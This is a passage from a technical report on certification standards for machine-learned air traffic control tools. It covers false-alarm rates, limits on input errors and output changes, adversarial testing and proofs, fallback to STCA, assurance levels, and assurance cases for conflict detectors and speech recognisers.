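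A year later, the same researchers gave lower figures in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008). They estimated that 62% of en route alerts and 44% of terminal alerts were unnecessary, the same percentages as for alerts that received no response. A standard therefore has to define a nuisance alert precisely, or applicants could report very different rates for the same tool.

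The American study described earlier found no slower responses to true alerts at centres with more false ones, but false alerts made up at most 58% of the total at any centre. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a much worse system in West Africa. Of 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 were false, mostly because the system displayed one aircraft as two when its radar and ADS-B tracks did not line up. That is about one alert a day, yet 7 of the 26 controllers surveyed said they inhibited the alarms, and 19 reported a higher workload. The survey was small and relied on the controllers' own accounts, but it suggests that the share of false alarms can matter more than their number.

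One false alarm per genuine warning would be a cautious starting point, because the American study found no harm in that range. With two genuine conflicts an hour, the hypothetical network could raise two false alarms an hour, or one per 37,800 evaluations if each alarm lasts for a single update. Controllers might accept more false alarms from a tool that warns eight minutes ahead, since its warnings need not interrupt them. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend graded alerts that become more conspicuous with urgency. The final number would have to come from simulator trials.

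### Limits on input errors and output changes

The declared perturbation set should give position errors in feet, velocity errors in feet per second and delays in seconds. It should include rounded altitudes, missing updates and biases that differ between the two aircraft. The developer also has to declare the operating conditions. EASA requires an operational design domain but doesn't explain how to define one, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) offers a table format for these conditions.

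A fixed limit on the output change would not work, because a small velocity error grows into a large distance over eight minutes. Even a perfect predictor has to respond to it. For two aircraft flying straight at the same level, the limit could be

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le 2(e+u\tau)+m .$$

Here $f$ is the predicted minimum distance, $e$ and $u$ are the largest position and velocity errors for each aircraft, and $\tau$ is the time to their closest approach. If the errors change that time, $\tau$ is the later of the two values. The first term is the largest change that the errors can cause in a straight-line prediction. The margin $m$, perhaps 0.5 NM, allows for irregularities in the network.

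At the ADS-B limits of 304 feet and 33 feet per second, the first term is 1.4 NM two minutes ahead and 5.3 NM eight minutes ahead. The eight-minute figure exceeds the separation minimum, so warnings that early would be of little use if velocities were that inaccurate. If the centre's tracking software keeps velocity errors within 5 feet per second, the first term at eight minutes falls to 0.9 NM and the total limit to 1.4 NM. The standard should therefore require that errors be measured at the centre where the tool will run.

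Even within this limit, errors in opposite directions can move the output by up to 2.8 NM, so a warning near the threshold could flicker on and off. The tool could prevent this by issuing a warning below 5 NM and withdrawing it only above 8 NM. The standard should also limit jumps between updates while both aircraft fly straight, which would expose jumps like the 8 NM one in the Zurich tool. It still needs the limit on missed conflicts, because a network that always predicted 20 NM would be stable but miss every conflict.

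### Attacks, proofs and monitors

The test set should include adversarial cases from two searches, one for errors that suppress a genuine warning and one for errors that create a false one. The developer should report the number of search steps and restarts.

A proof is feasible for parts of the problem. Eight numbers are enough to describe a pair of aircraft if the developer measures relative to one of them: two for relative position, two speeds, the angle between the headings, the altitude difference and two climb rates. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals gives 100 million boxes, which would take 28 hours to check at a millisecond each. But if positions extend over 200 NM, each box is 20 NM wide, which is probably too coarse for proving a limit of 1.4 NM. Thirty intervals give 656 billion boxes, which would take 21 years to check on one processor. The standard could instead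 require proofs around selected recorded encounters and for a few broad rules. One rule could be that two aircraft at the same level, 20 to 40 NM apart and flying straight at each other, always trigger a warning.

The input monitor needs measured detection and false-alarm rates for each type of fault, and its alarms count towards the same proposed allowance of two an hour. If it checks each of 15 aircraft every five seconds, it makes 10,800 checks an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 then adds about one alarm an hour, half the allowance.

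### Fallback and service

STCA is a suitable fallback only if it doesn't use the network's output. EUROCONTROL's guidelines distinguish safety nets such as STCA from decision support tools, which aim to improve overall performance and may change how controllers work. The hypothetical network is a decision support tool. The guidelines say that STCA's presence "is ignored when calculating sector capacity". A centre could therefore keep STCA as a final protection but couldn't use it to justify handling more traffic.

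After retraining or compressing the network, the developer should repeat the tests, searches and proofs on the version that will enter service. Running the old and new versions on the same encounters would show where their warnings differ. The developer should also do these checks when a new surveillance tracker is introduced.

The centre should record every evaluation, including those without a warning. At 100 bytes per evaluation, the records for a busy hour would take up about 7.6 megabytes. EUROCONTROL already recommends keeping records of all STCA alerts and analysing whether each was justified. If an STCA alert occurs without an earlier warning from the network, the network may have missed a conflict, although a sudden manoeuvre could also explain the missing warning.

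### Requirements by assurance level

SAE International and EUROCAE plan to vary the objectives and evidence in their draft standard with the effect of a failure on safety. Applied to the conflict-warning network, this principle could lead to the following requirements:

| Requirement | AL5 (minor effect) | AL3 (major effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Taken from sensor specifications | Measured at the centre, including biases and missing updates |
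| Output change | Tested with random errors on recorded encounters | Also tested with searches for the worst change |
| Adversarial cases | One standard search | Several searches by people outside the development team |
| Proof | Optional | For selected encounters and broad rules |
| Monitor | Range checks | Comparison between sensors, with measured rates |
| Fallback | STCA in operation | Also simulator trials of a failure in peak traffic |
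| Retrained or compressed network | Repeat the tests | Repeat tests, searches and proofs, with new test data where needed |
| Recording | Warnings and network version | Every evaluation, with regular review |

The right assurance level depends on how the centre uses the tool. If controllers still check for conflicts themselves and the traffic limit stays the same, a missed warning may have only a minor effect. If managers raise the limit because of the tool, controllers depend on it more, and AL3 or higher becomes appropriate. The draft standard would not apply above AL3, and an authority could then ask for proof across the whole domain or require conventional software to perform the safety function.

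### Prescribe the method or the property?

The main argument for prescribing training methods is that an inspector can check whether a developer trained on sensor errors and used ten search steps per batch, but can't easily check a claim about every possible input. A small company would also know exactly what to do to comply. And measurements of robustness have gaps, since searches miss failures and proofs cover limited regions.

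A training method prescribed by a standard may later prove inadequate. A standard written in 2015, for example, might have prescribed the one-step method of adversarial training, which was then new. A developer could have followed it and produced a network that a stronger attack defeats on every image. A good method can also be wrong for a particular task. Training a network to give the same answer on both sides of a 5 NM threshold could make a conflict warning come late, just as it could delay an avoidance turn. The Zurich tool's decision trees don't have a useful gradient, so a rule requiring gradient-based training would not apply to them, while a limit on output change would apply to both trees and networks.

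DO-178C is a precedent for leaving the method open. It sets 71 objectives for software at DAL A and 26 at DAL D, but it doesn't prescribe a programming language. Separate supplements cover particular techniques. DO-333, for example, lets developers replace some tests with proofs. Nineteen years passed between the previous edition, in 1992, and DO-178C, so a training method written into the main text of such a standard could remain there long after researchers had abandoned it.

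Regulators already differ on this question. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence for six characteristics: sensitivity (the change in output when the input changes), precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence and completeness of the data. EASA's main concerns are that the standard may come too late for its rulemaking and that it must continue to cover air traffic systems.

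The FAA has tried its approach on a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising levels to pilots. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is only DAL D. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network complies with existing rules, using evidence about its design, training data and test results. So an authority can agree on evidence for a neural network before a dedicated standard exists, but the same approach may not work for functions whose failures are more serious.

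Paul, Prince and colleagues use an even more general approach, called Overarching Properties, in a report for the FAA on a runway alignment system. A developer has to show that the specified behaviour is what users need, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. These properties would suit almost any technology, but an authority can't use them to judge whether one conflict detector is more robust than another.

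This lack of comparability is the best argument against a standard that specifies only the property. DO-178C suggests a solution, because it leaves the design to the developer but prescribes a measure of test coverage, MC/DC, at DAL A. A standard for learned tools could prescribe how to derive the perturbation set, how thoroughly to search it and which results to report. An authority could also run every applicant's tool on a private set of encounters. Search methods will become outdated too, so they belong in an annex that the committee can revise often.

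Overall, the evidence favours prescribing the property and its measurement, with process rules, such as independent test data, where the measurements depend on them.

### A speech recogniser

These requirements fit a speech recogniser less well, because there is no agreed perturbation set for speech. A developer can state noise in decibels and speech rate as a percentage, but accents have no comparable unit. The standard could instead require a list of accents, receivers and noise conditions, with a minimum number of real recordings for each combination.

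Ten accents and three levels of radio quality give 30 combinations. For each combination, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 flight levels are wrong takes about 3,000 calls without an error, or 90,000 calls in all. At the average length of the ATCO2 recordings, that is about 160 hours of transcribed radio traffic. A centre that can't collect this much could declare fewer conditions or accept a weaker claim.

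For a speech recognition tool, the standard should limit how often wrong callsigns and clearances reach the controller's screen without an alarm, rather than the word error rate. It shouldn't require proof that small changes to a given input leave the output unchanged, because current tools can't prove this for large speech networks. Radio calls that overlap or lose their first syllable should take priority over adversarial noise because they happen without an attacker.

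The remaining requirements need only small changes. The comparison with the autopilot's selected altitude can serve as the monitor, and typing can serve as the fallback. The tests should be repeated when new waypoint names are added. Recordings from service are especially useful because controllers' corrections reveal errors, though only the ones they notice.

### Assurance cases for ground systems

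An assurance case is a structured argument linking a claim about a system to its evidence. The approach is well established for ground systems. EUROCONTROL (2006) published a safety argument for conventional STCA that air navigation services could adapt to their own systems. For learned components, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes templates with a safety monitor around the learned part. Gabreau and colleagues designed their argument patterns for both airborne and ground products, but applied them to the airborne system ACAS Xu.

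*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent example from air traffic control. It covers a simulator of the en route airspace around London, which the British air navigation service NATS and its research partners built to train and test AI controllers. The simulator includes a learned model of how aircraft climb and descend. The framework's top-level claim is that the simulator is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Below this are narrower claims, each with the evidence it needs and the assumptions behind it.

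Keane and colleagues don't yet claim to have proved their case, and they leave out safety and security because the simulator is not an operational tool. Their work still matters for conflict detection because a developer may need simulated traffic to test whether a detector misses conflicts. If the simulated climbs are more regular than real ones, the detector will perform better in tests than it would with real traffic.

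A related case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, covers an agent trained in this simulator to recommend turns and altitude changes. The agent went through a simulation-based qualification adapted from the assessment of NATS trainees. Such an assessment is a useful test of competence but weak evidence of robustness. An examiner can reasonably assume that a trainee who handles one encounter will handle an almost identical one, but that assumption is not safe for a neural network.

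Assurance cases can also cover how people use a tool. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) applies one to a learned monitor for a robotic arm in human spaceflight. It addresses missed faults, false alarms and the risk that operators become complacent. A conflict-warning tool would need the same argument about complacency, supported by simulator trials in which the tool misses a conflict.

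One claim in the assurance case would be that surveillance errors change the hypothetical network's output by no more than the permitted amount. Searches and proofs would provide the evidence. The claim would assume that velocity errors stay within 5 feet per second, and service records could test that assumption. If a new tracker doubled the velocity error, a straight-line prediction eight minutes ahead could shift by 1.7 NM instead of 0.9, and the centre could use the assurance case to identify which tests to repeat before using the tracker.
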